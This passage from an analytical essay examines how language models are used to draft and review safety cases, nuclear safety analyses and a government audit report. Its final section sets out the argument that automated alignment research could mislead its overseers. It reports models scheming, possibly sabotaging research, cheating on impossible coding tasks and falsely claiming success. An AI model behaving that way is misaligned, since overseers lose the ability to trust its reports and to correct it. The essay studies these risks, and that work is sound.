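Models have done better as critics. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports an early experiment with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. Gohar and Lutz gave the model one claim at a time and asked it to find every defeater, as an expert safety analyst would. The claims came from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for the battery of a small drone. Human analysts had already written 123 defeaters for these claims.

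Two raters compared the lists. The model had almost no information about either system, but it fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched over a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five reasonable defeaters for the drone that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might drain its battery by repeatedly dodging something, such as birds, which do sometimes attack drones.

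The misses were more worrying than you would expect from their number. Gohar and Lutz found that the model struggled with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim at the collider was about what the protection system would do when it lost a 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model assumed it was. The Nimrod's managers had similarly assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

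Viger, of the University of Toronto, presented the best evidence in favour of these tools. Three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a model had written, and eight practitioners used the method while working on safety cases. The practitioners found the suggestions clear and easy to review, and added about 32% of them to their cases. Only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone about 30%, so each would have missed many without the other.

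Viger also argued that asking a model for defeaters is fairly safe. If a defeater is false, an engineer loses some time over an unfounded doubt, whereas a false claim in an assurance argument creates false confidence. He wanted engineers to keep searching for defeaters themselves, and the practitioners found the model most useful as a check after their own first pass.

This is a good argument for any single defeater, but a long list is riskier, because an engineer who has spent the day dismissing silly doubts may dismiss a serious one. Eight practitioners is also a very small sample, and adding a defeater to a case does not prove that the defeater exposes a real flaw. Some of Viger's collaborators work for Critical Systems Labs, which has since built the method into its safety case software.

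### The NASA examination

Graydon and Lehman (2025), two researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, were much less impressed. They had noticed growing enthusiasm for AI in aircraft certification, and in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* they asked whether there was "any science behind the buzz". They found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments. Only three were conference papers, and the rest were workshop papers, preprints, theses and a position paper. Seven works proposed that models write arguments, six that they suggest defeaters and four that they translate parts of an argument into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use.

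Only eight of the 14 described any study of whether the idea worked. Graydon and Lehman sorted these studies into three kinds:

- Knowledge checks quizzed a model about a notation. One group asked 13 factual questions, such as how many kinds of element a goal structure has, and set six small exercises.
- Replication checks tested whether a model could reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people had written.
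- Comparative studies tested which model or which style of prompt worked best, usually by scoring the results against a human-made example.

The quizzes on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) prove very little, because the answers are in manuals that anyone can read online. A model that passes has learned the rules of GSN but may be unable to write a sound argument about a braking system.

Replication looks more convincing, and Gohar and Lutz's experiment tested for it. Graydon and Lehman gave two main reasons for doubt. The human examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model may have reproduced its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what real aircraft standards require. Some researchers had marked a model down for not producing the "right number" of defeaters, though nobody knows what that number is.

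Even with a fresh, full-sized example, a match would show only that the model agrees with whoever wrote the original. A model that reproduced the Nimrod project team's hazard log, with H73 rated "Tolerable", would have received full marks. Comparative studies that use the same kind of benchmark have the same weakness.

Most of the 14 works justified automation by pointing out that people make mistakes. Graydon and Lehman replied that people are still involved when a model drafts the argument, but the engineer who used to write it now supervises the model. They wrote, "Supervision is a different task; we don't know how well humans do it".

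An engineer who writes a claim about the sandbox has to find out what the sandbox connects to, and may come across the build script while doing so. If she supervises an AI's draft instead, she reads a fluent paragraph and has to notice that something is missing, but nothing forces her to open the configuration files. Public bodies have already received AI-drafted documents, so people are supervising such drafts without much evidence about how well they do it.

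Graydon and Lehman listed 14 open questions about the whole process, including whether engineers would still notice evidence against their argument, whether they would seek more evidence when they needed it, and what certification would cost in total. They doubted that automating "some typing" would save much, because thinking is the expensive part of an assurance argument. They also wanted researchers to compare the models with cheaper aids. If models are useful because they have learned common defeaters, a printed checklist of common defeaters might do as well.

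They also questioned what the defeater studies had measured. Some published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which engineers should already have found in their hazard analysis. If so, the model may be repeating work that a competent team has already done or, worse, a team might use it to replace that work.

They concluded that the studies had not demonstrated efficacy and that the tools remained experimental. Their description of language models as producers of "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of text written without regard for truth, has aged worse than the rest of their case. It describes how a model produces a sentence, but an engineer needs to know how often the sentence is wrong, and newer models are probably wrong less often. The question about supervision remains, and better models may make it more pressing, since people find it hard to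 stay alert for rare errors.

Viger's work with practitioners partly answers the objection, because it involved people using the tool. Its headline results did not cover whether the practitioners missed anything they would have found without the tool.

### Models as reviewers

If people supervise drafts poorly, a second model might do the job instead. *LLMs as Judges* tested four models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on four GSN cases, for two automotive systems, a pump that delivers pain relief and a messaging server. Each model applied the four argument-review steps in the GSN standard, from understanding the argument to attacking it. Three prompt styles, with five repetitions of each, brought the total to 960 reviews. Two researchers agreed on grading guidelines, and one of them graded every review.

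The models were sometimes helpful. The pump's safety case contained the goal "Overinfusion is mitigated" with nothing underneath it, and DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap and suggested suitable test results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also identified it, but incorrectly flagged another goal with the same label as unsupported. All four models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, and all four missed some of the unsupported goals.

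The grader scored usefulness from 1 (best) to 5. The models' average scores ranged from 3.15 to 4.65 with a bare instruction, and improved to between 1.55 and 3.95 with step-by-step instructions. The models were generally most useful at finding structural errors. They did worse when a judgement depended on outside documents. They had none of these documents, so they were in much the same position as a reviewer who lacks the test reports.

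The models also rated the safety cases, and their agreement ranged from -0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. DeepSeek-R1 was usually the harshest, and the two OpenAI models were the most lenient. A company that can choose its own AI reviewer could therefore choose a lenient one and still truthfully report that an independent model had examined its case.

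Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to automate another part of the checking. They used the defeaters from the Toronto project, 172 by their count. Two people had graded how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why, using 0 for missing, 1 for generic and 2 for specific and reasonable.

The two human graders often disagreed. For the "why" of the defeaters about a car's cruise control, they gave the same grade in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, because both gave mostly 2s. Across the parts and both systems, their agreement beyond chance ranged from about zero to 0.44.

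Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier, mainly on defeaters the two raters had agreed on, and tested it on the disputed ones. They reported an average F1 of 0.84 for a "general match" with both raters, but the classifier scored only between 0.43 and 0.69 against either rater alone.

The higher figure appears to count a grade as correct if it matches either person's. On the disputed defeaters, neither person gave a 0 for "what" or "why", so wherever they differed, one had given a 1 and the other a 2. Any grade of 1 or 2 would then have counted as correct. The classifier gave a 2 at least 85% of the time, and approving of nearly everything could explain why it was more consistent than the two people.

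### Bloomfield's trials

*People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a test of Google's Gemini Pro on 285 claims from real safety cases. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to develop Assurance 2.0, had the model turn each claim into a formal statement with a subject, a verb and an object, so that software could check the logic. The model then translated each statement back into English for comparison with the original.

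The wording matched for 101 claims, and another 148 kept their meaning with small differences. The other 36, about 13% of the total, lost or changed meaning. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and another claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". At that rate, a safety case with 50 claims would contain about six altered ones, and the software would check the logic of all 50 without flagging the changes.

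Translating back also hides some errors. One of the "claims" was a heading with no verb, "Threat assessment by system architecture". Bloomfield pointed out that if the model had wrongly added "is adequate" when formalising it, the translation back into English would have repeated the phrase and matched the formal version, even though a heading had become a favourable finding. But he thought that a claim that is hard to formalise may need attention anyway, so the failures can be useful to an engineer who examines them.

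Next he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to claims from an engineering project's report. Both listed similar central risks, including faulty tools, incomplete requirements and compiler errors. Gemini added doubts about the safety case's own logic, and ChatGPT added the danger that tools create false confidence. Neither found the defeater that Bloomfield considered key, although both found the general class it belonged to. An engineer who already suspected the specific problem might have identified it from the general class, but someone else could easily have written a general answer and looked no further.

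He then tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed. Biologists have a method for this called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them and put them back, and later see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. If the second catch contains many tagged fish, the lake probably holds few others. The estimate is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total. Bloomfield treated the two models' lists as the two catches. With about 40 defeaters listed, the formula suggested a total of about 70. For the 20 most important, it suggested about 30. He called the figures "not meaningful" and offered them only as a hint of what might be possible.

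The formula works only if a fish caught the first time is no more likely than the others to be caught the second time. Suppose a system has 100 defeaters and each of two models finds 40. If the models search independently, the second will find 40% of the first one's 40, so they will share 16, and 40 × 40 / 16 correctly gives 100. But two models trained on much of the same text tend to find the same defeaters. If they share 32, the formula gives 50, which is half the true number.

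When the models' habits are alike, this error always makes the estimate too reassuring. Defeaters that neither model could think of are left out of it entirely. Bloomfield himself named the lack of independence as a drawback. The same difficulty affects *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which proposes a Delphi panel consisting only of language models to estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims of an AI safety case. In a Delphi panel, experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. Using models makes this procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but several models with the same blind spot can agree on an estimate without making it more credible.

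### The "worse" safety report

Bloomfield asked twice in his slides why he had preferred the "worse" of two safety reports. He did not state an answer there, but the rest of what he said suggests one. He distinguished people who struggle and *therefore* produce a good safety case from people who produce a good one *despite* struggling. Engineers come to understand their system through the first kind of struggle, while the second is only effort, such as formatting, cross-referencing and finding the right document among hundreds.

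A model that removes only the second kind of struggle is useful to everyone, but one that removes both also takes away the benefit that Habli and colleagues thought engineers might get from writing a safety case. A rough report may show where its author got stuck, what she tried and what still worries her, and a reviewer can ask her about it. A model that removes these signs improves the report only as a document. Bloomfield concluded that a company will automate different things depending on whether it values the document or the understanding.

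He thought a dialogue with a model about defeaters could build understanding, and that using two models could provide a useful second opinion. But he found the exercise "somewhat addictive", and warned that it could replace actual thinking and swamp the important issues.

He also demonstrated software that assembles an argument from explicit general rules, which he calls theories, and gives the language model only a supporting role. Reviewers could then focus on whether the theories are valid and fit the system, and treat the rest as "knitting". This might save effort without hiding the reasoning, though he admitted that the theories are hard to understand and that the approach relies heavily on tools.

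### When polish stops being evidence

Good presentation has given reviewers some evidence that a team knows its system well, because it used to take work that such a team could do more easily. The following example uses invented numbers to show what happens when good presentation takes less work.

Before reading a safety case, a reviewer thinks a system is 80% likely to be safe. In her experience, 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones arrive with a polished case. Out of 100 systems, she would expect polished cases for 72 of the 80 safe ones and 6 of the 20 unsafe ones. A polished case therefore raises the chance that the system is safe to 72 out of 78, or 92%.

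Now suppose that AI drafting gives 95% of both groups a polished case.

| Out of 100 systems | Before AI drafting | With AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, polished case | 72 | 76 |
| Unsafe, polished case | 6 | 19 |
| Safe, rough case | 8 | 4 |
| Unsafe, rough case | 14 | 1 |
| Chance of safety, given a polished case | 92% | 80% |
| Chance of safety, given a rough case | 36% | 80% |

A polished case should now leave the reviewer's estimate that a system is safe at 80%, where it started. She has also lost a warning sign, since a rough case used to lower her estimate to 36%. If she doesn't realise this has changed, she will keep treating systems with polished cases as 92% likely to be safe, and will expect about 7 of the 95 to be unsafe when 19 are.

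The two groups do not have to become exactly equal for this to happen. If AI drafting gave 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones a polished case, polish would raise her estimate only to about 83%. This illustration covers only what she can infer from the quality of the writing. Real reviewers also read the content, and a model that found a genuine defeater might lead the company to fix the system, which would raise the share of systems that are safe.

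A reviewer could still give some weight to polish if she knew which cases people had written without AI. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained classifiers to distinguish human-written cases from machine-written ones, using both the text and the argument's structure. On a test set of 11 human-written and 61 machine-written cases, their better classifiers reached F1 scores of roughly 0.94 to 0.98. Because the set was so lopsided, a program that always answered "machine" would have scored about 0.92. The best classifiers clearly beat that, making about two errors where the program would have made 11.

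It is less clear what the classifiers had learned to recognise. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledged that the classifiers may have picked up traces of the prompt used to add links to the machine-written cases. Of the 46 human-written cases in the whole collection, 39 came from a single drone project and had a format that none of the machine-written cases or other human-written cases used, so a classifier could have done well by recognising that project. All the machine-written cases came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, and another model's drafts might look different.

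Ikhwantri and Marijan proposed that engineers use the classifier to flag machine-written cases for closer human inspection, in case they contain invented facts. They did not claim to detect bad arguments. Flagging would help while machine-written cases are a minority. Once most companies draft with AI, the classifier would flag nearly everything, and a reviewer with fixed hours could not inspect all of it more closely.

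## AI-drafted documents that public bodies have already received

Most studies of these tools used small academic examples, but AI-drafted text has already reached people who have to act on it. A US national laboratory had a model write part of a nuclear safety analysis and asked its own specialists to review it. An Australian government department accepted a consultancy's report before anyone told it that AI had completed the footnotes.

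### A reactor safety chapter from Idaho

Luse (2025) reported in *These Companies Want To Use AI To Make Cheaper and Cleaner Energy* that a US reactor licence application can easily exceed 10,000 pages and take regulators up to two years to review. Idaho National Laboratory (2025), a US Department of Energy laboratory, announced in July 2025 that it would use a Microsoft tool to write the kind of engineering and safety analysis reports that companies submit when they apply to build or run a nuclear plant.

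*Microsoft and Idaho National Lab Partner to Use AI* (Dougherty, 2025) reports that Microsoft's systems had learned from a large archive of successful applications. A tool trained that way would learn what gets approved as well as what is safe. The laboratory tested a simpler version, which gave GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024, passages from the project's own design documents.

In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used several AI agents to research, write and review the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a facility where companies will test small reactors. They assumed the facility would host a generic gas-cooled reactor that existed only on paper. The laboratory's nuclear safety analysts then read the chapter.

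The analysts found many problems in the draft. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which the reactor's design did not rely on, and gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20. It also contained leftover prompts and fragments of the agents' conversations with each other.

The team found a more worrying error when it compared one section with versions by newer models. The design document set the leak limit for the containment building at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, a figure that no source document supported. Anyone who relied on the draft would have passed a building that leaked at 8,000. The sentence looked normal, so a reviewer could catch the error only by knowing the right figure or looking it up.

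The newer models, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both gave the correct limit. On a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores being better, the team gave the Microsoft tool an average of 2.5, ChatGPT 3.3 and Claude 5. Claude also cited the document and section for each technical fact, which makes reviewing much easier. These scores cover a single section, but they suggest that many of the draft's faults came from an old model.

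The analysts estimated that the draft would save about half the time it takes to write the analysis by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues later call this saving "demonstrated", although it was never measured. They had no approved chapter in the same format to compare the draft with, so they could not tell how many errors the analysts had missed.

They also count it as an advantage that the people who ran the tool were not nuclear safety specialists. Haddon-Cave had complained about safety cases written by people who barely knew the aircraft. In Idaho, specialists did at least read the draft, but they had not helped write the prompts, and the draft often gave too much or too little detail.

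### From a draft to a licence

In March 2026, DOE announced a second test. Gordian, a tool from the start-up Everstar, converted an existing safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page draft in the format of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. DOE said this took one day instead of the usual four to six weeks. *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (Smith, 2026) reports that the tool also listed information that a full application would still need. According to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient*, a human specialist then checked the draft for accuracy, grammar and technical depth.

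DOE said that Gordian uses engineering and physics models so that its results are computed and verified. But the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* reported that the tool still needed work on distinguishing a parameter's safety limits, which a plant must not cross, from its operating range, where the plant normally runs. Correct arithmetic does not prevent this mistake, because the tool can compute a value correctly and still mislabel it.

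Both tests were demonstrations, but companies have begun to use such tools on real projects. Luse reports that Last Energy, a reactor developer, worked with Everstar on a 50-page environmental assessment and finished it in one week instead of eight. Everstar stands to gain from that figure, and an environmental assessment is not a safety argument. Slides on the NRC's website list two more pilot projects for the Microsoft tool: a licence renewal for Idaho State University's reactor and an application by the company Radiant for a microreactor.

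The reactor company is still the applicant and has to show that its design meets the NRC's requirements. DOE expects experts to validate what the AI writes.

The NRC collaborated on the Everstar test, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Its officials have spoken mainly about the agency's own use of AI. One of them, Nicholas Buggs, said its experts are "always validating" what the software produces. In September 2026 the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said she wanted AI to help technical reviewers find information faster "without compromising the quality or independence" of the agency's decisions, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Policy on applications that AI has helped to write seems less advanced. In April 2026, the DOE team was still seeking a formal NRC working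 group on such applications.

The NRC has just finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analyses and test data from DOE and military reactor projects. The agency says it will still review each application independently. National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes draft NRC guidance that would let staff "adjust the focus and depth" of their review where DOE has already examined a design.

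Suppose the false leak limit had entered a DOE safety analysis and no one had caught it. A second AI tool converts the analysis accurately, so the NRC application also gives 10,500. A specialist compares the two documents and finds that they agree. The NRC reviewer knows that DOE has already examined the containment building and works on something else, so the error remains even though everyone followed their procedures.

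An experienced engineer might still notice it, but the NRC is losing such people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

Critics see AI drafting as part of a wider push for speed. Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025) examines AI drafting alongside policies that would relax established methods of risk analysis and thresholds of acceptable risk so that nuclear facilities can open sooner. It questions whether the public should bear the risks of "unsubstantiated, fast-tracked initiatives" that may not benefit civil energy users. Supporters of faster licensing reply that the existing process is slow and expensive.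 Everstar's chief executive told Luse that one client had to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and months in review, to correct what was "essentially a typo". AI could remove much of that kind of waste without much danger. The critics' case is stronger where the process is slow because an engineer is working out whether the plant is safe.

### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) enforces jobseekers' obligations through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which can suspend or cancel their income support. In December 2024, DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind the framework followed the law and the department's own policies. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025 for about A$440,000. DEWR wanted the report for much the same purpose as a safety case, to get an independent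 expert judgement on whether a complex system worked as intended.

A letter from Deloitte in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* explains how the firm used AI. DEWR had agreed that a ChatGPT-based tool could help to analyse the system's code. Shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team regarded both jobs as publishing tasks. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

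Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, alerted the media to a report "full of fabricated references", according to AP. On 22 August a journalist asked DEWR about several of them. Six footnotes cited a book, with page numbers, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that it did not exist. Another footnote cited a non-existent article by Carolyn Adams. A few days later the journalist asked about *Amato*, the court case that AI had helped to summarise. The report quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name was Davies, the orders had no such paragraphs, and the quotation appeared nowhere in them.

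DEWR checked the report's footnotes before accepting it. An email in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* shows that an official listed broken links in 11 footnotes and three problems with page numbers. This check was about formatting, though other staff may have studied the argument. The citation of Crawford's book had no link, so testing links would not have flagged it.

After the journalist's questions, officials checked the references one by one and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. Many of these had only minor errors, such as a misspelt name. The officials were inconsistent, flagging a wrong report number in some footnotes and marking the same number "Accurate" in others. They also passed a web address ending in repeated fragments that look very much like leftover chatbot output.

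### What Deloitte changed

On 22 August, Deloitte wrongly assured DEWR that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". The incorrect summary of *Amato* was in the body of the report. Deloitte corrected the summary and the citations in September. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes. DEWR published the new version in October and had to replace it with another corrected version in February 2026.

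The department was also angry that Deloitte had not told it about the AI. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote in a letter in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but "at no point" told DEWR that AI had caused them. She demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and it did. Deloitte's chief executive later apologised, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

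The findings and recommendations did not change, which may well be justified, since Deloitte had also examined the code, read internal documents and interviewed staff. The report criticised the system, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found that cancellations of income support under the framework were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy. However, that finding does not confirm Deloitte's analysis of the code, and Deloitte's list of corrections did not include repeating the analysis. The accuracy of the code analysis still matters because DEWR plans to start restoring the framework on 26 October 2026, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*.

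If so many references could be wrong without affecting the report's conclusions, as Deloitte argued, then the conclusions had not depended on those references. The replacements also suggest this, because Deloitte could change the sources without changing the sentences that cited them. It had cited six different sets of pages in the nonexistent book attributed to Crawford, and it proposed to replace all six with the same real chapter, without page numbers. It replaced the nonexistent article on social security attributed to Adams with a real one about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office, and added another source.

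### Why invented references are easy to catch

The Idaho analysts, who knew about reactors and were looking for faults, found technical errors. DEWR's officials checked links and page numbers, and trusted Deloitte to get the sources and the legal summary right. In both cases, some of the errors that came to light took far more knowledge to spot than others.

| Error | Document | What a reviewer needs to catch it |
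|---|---|---|
| Leftover prompts | Idaho chapter | A careful read |
| Invented book | Deloitte report | A library catalogue |
| Invented quotation from a judge | Deloitte report | The court's orders |
| Leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500 | Idaho chapter | The design document |
| Boric acid control in a gas-cooled reactor | Idaho chapter | Knowledge of the reactor's design |
| Real article that may not support the claim | Deloitte report | A close reading of the article and the argument |

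The last row concerns Terry Carney, another welfare scholar. Deloitte had given one of his articles the wrong title, which was easy to correct. The journalist also pointed out a conflict that checking a library catalogue cannot settle. Deloitte had cited the article to support a modular computer system, while Carney argued against "excessive restricted conditionality" in welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and kept its recommendation.

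A citation to an invented book is unusually easy for a reviewer to catch, because anyone can check whether a book exists without understanding the report or having access to the computer system. A company can also have software look up every reference before submitting a document, so this kind of error should become rarer whether or not the analysis improves.

An invented reference is a good reason to distrust the rest of a document, because it shows that nobody looked up the source. The absence of invented references is much weaker evidence that a document is sound, because a report can cite only real works and still misread them, copy a wrong limit from an earlier report or leave out a hazard. An omitted hazard is the hardest of these errors to catch, because reviewers have no citation to check.

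## The argument that automated alignment research could mislead its own reviewers

The Idaho and Deloitte documents described systems that people had built and could inspect. AI developers plan to go further and have AI agents do much of the research into whether the next AI system is safe. This is part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that companies see little alternative, because AI may soon improve too fast for human safety researchers to keep up.

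In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automating alignment research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They present no experiments, so each step of their argument needs separate support.

### One generation of agents assesses the next

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent 0 helps human researchers study Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them study Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report, a collection of test results or one person's judgement. If it shows a low enough risk, the developer releases the new agent,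 which then helps assess its successor.

The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, which means that about one in a hundred of the agents given a 1% risk of scheming should be scheming. The new agent will also do research, so the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research. A mistake in one round can therefore carry over into every later round.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be wrong even if the research agents have no hidden objectives. The plan could also fail because Agent 0 was scheming from the start and sabotaged the work, or because nobody found a way to make the next agent safe, but they set both possibilities aside. If they are right, a developer could prove that its research agents were not scheming and still get a dangerously wrong answer from them.

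### Work that nobody can mark reliably

Some research tasks have a clear test, such as whether a proof is valid. Others are "fuzzy", but people can still judge many of these well. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define "bus". Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong, because asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

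Bowkis and colleagues think that safety assessments depend on at least two such tasks. One is deciding what a test result implies. It is unsafe to test a powerful agent by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer from a good score on the substitute about the agent's behaviour when the stakes are real. The other is combining many results that could all be wrong for the same reason.

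Scientists have often misjudged evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and they gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a developer may release a dangerous agent before anyone finds the error.

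This argument is most convincing for sudden catastrophes. Developers learn from smaller failures, and a coding assistant that harmlessly edited a build script would give its company a useful warning. But a warning helps only if someone recognises it. A burst duct on one Nimrod aircraft, XV227, did not prevent the later loss of another.

Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, takes a partly more hopeful view in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much experimental alignment research looks like normal science, which people evaluate fairly well, though he expects some alignment work to be especially hard to evaluate. His view is compatible with the Institute's argument, because a reviewer may be able to check that an experiment ran properly and still misjudge what it implies about a more capable agent.

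At first, people would make most of these larger judgements and agents would run the experiments. But even an agent that only searches for harmful behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to present what it finds. Later, agents may invent the measures of safety themselves, and a flaw in one measure would affect every study that tried to improve scores on it.

### Why reviewers might miss more of an agent's errors

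People also make mistakes in alignment research, so Bowkis and colleagues need to show that an agent's mistakes would be harder to find. They give five reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Developers train models partly on human approval. Like choosing the draft most likely to pass review, this leaves errors where reviewers don't look. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that training "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work". Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

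Those tests show that models misreport their work, but not that reviewers fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Human researchers want approval too, from referees and funders. The difference between models and human researchers may be largest on fuzzy tasks, where a developer has no objective result to reward and has to rely on someone's opinion.

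Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes, which human researchers would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. However, unfamiliar mistakes aren't always subtle, as the leftover prompts in the Idaho chapter showed. Once reviewers know about revealing file names, they can use software to search for them. The problem would persist if each new generation of agents made new kinds of mistakes.

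Weak evidence suggests that models' errors resemble human ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models with human forecasters on questions about future events. Before ChatGPT's release, the humans' biases varied across five topics much as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. A correlation based on five topics could easily be due to chance, and forecasting is very different from designing experiments.

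A simpler problem is that agents can write far more papers than people can read, so there will be more errors in total and less time to look for each one. This would matter less if the extra work included independent attempts to repeat important results, but someone has to decide which results are important. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the papers worth reading, but would then depend on the agent's judgement.

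Finally, agents might produce arguments that no human can follow. This is a forecast about far more capable systems, and Bowkis and colleagues give no current example. Such an argument would lead to a false assessment only if a reviewer accepted it without understanding it. If she refused, the developer would have no assessment but would not be misled. But she might accept it if the launch date were close and a rival were about to release its own system.

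The remaining reason is that agents may make correlated errors if they share training data or are copies of one model. Researchers have tested this reason most directly, and simple arithmetic shows how much it could matter.

### Ten favourable studies

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming and all assume the same theory of why agents behave as they do. Their example doesn't include numbers, so the figures below are invented for illustration.

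Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Each study comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the agent is not scheming and 0.45 if it is, so a favourable result halves the odds of scheming. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results halve the odds ten times, which leaves odds of 1 to 4,096, a probability of 0.024%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false. In that case the studies can't detect scheming, and each comes out favourable with probability 0.9 either way. After ten favourable results the odds of scheming are

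1/4 × (0.8 × 1/1,024 + 0.2) ≈ 0.050

which is a probability of 4.8%, about 200 times higher than before.

| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared theory may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 4.8% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 4.8% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely change the risk, but a single investigation that reduced the chance of the theory being false from 20% to 2% would lower it to about 0.5%. Reviewers should therefore check what the studies have in common before considering how many there are.

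Trusting AI-written research less helps somewhat, but it does not replace finding the theory that the studies share. Suppose reviewers let each favourable study reduce the odds of scheming by a quarter instead of a half. If they still treat the ten studies as independent, they arrive at 1.4%, less than a third of the true figure.

This can happen even if none of the ten studies contains a mistake of its own. A human team that believed the same theory would have the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on each other, as one way to map such connections. These diagrams can include only connections that someone has thought of.

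### How alike the models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase.

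People might also converge on the same wrong answers, because some are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues compared the models with random guessing, but the Institute's argument holds only if models are more alike than human researchers are.

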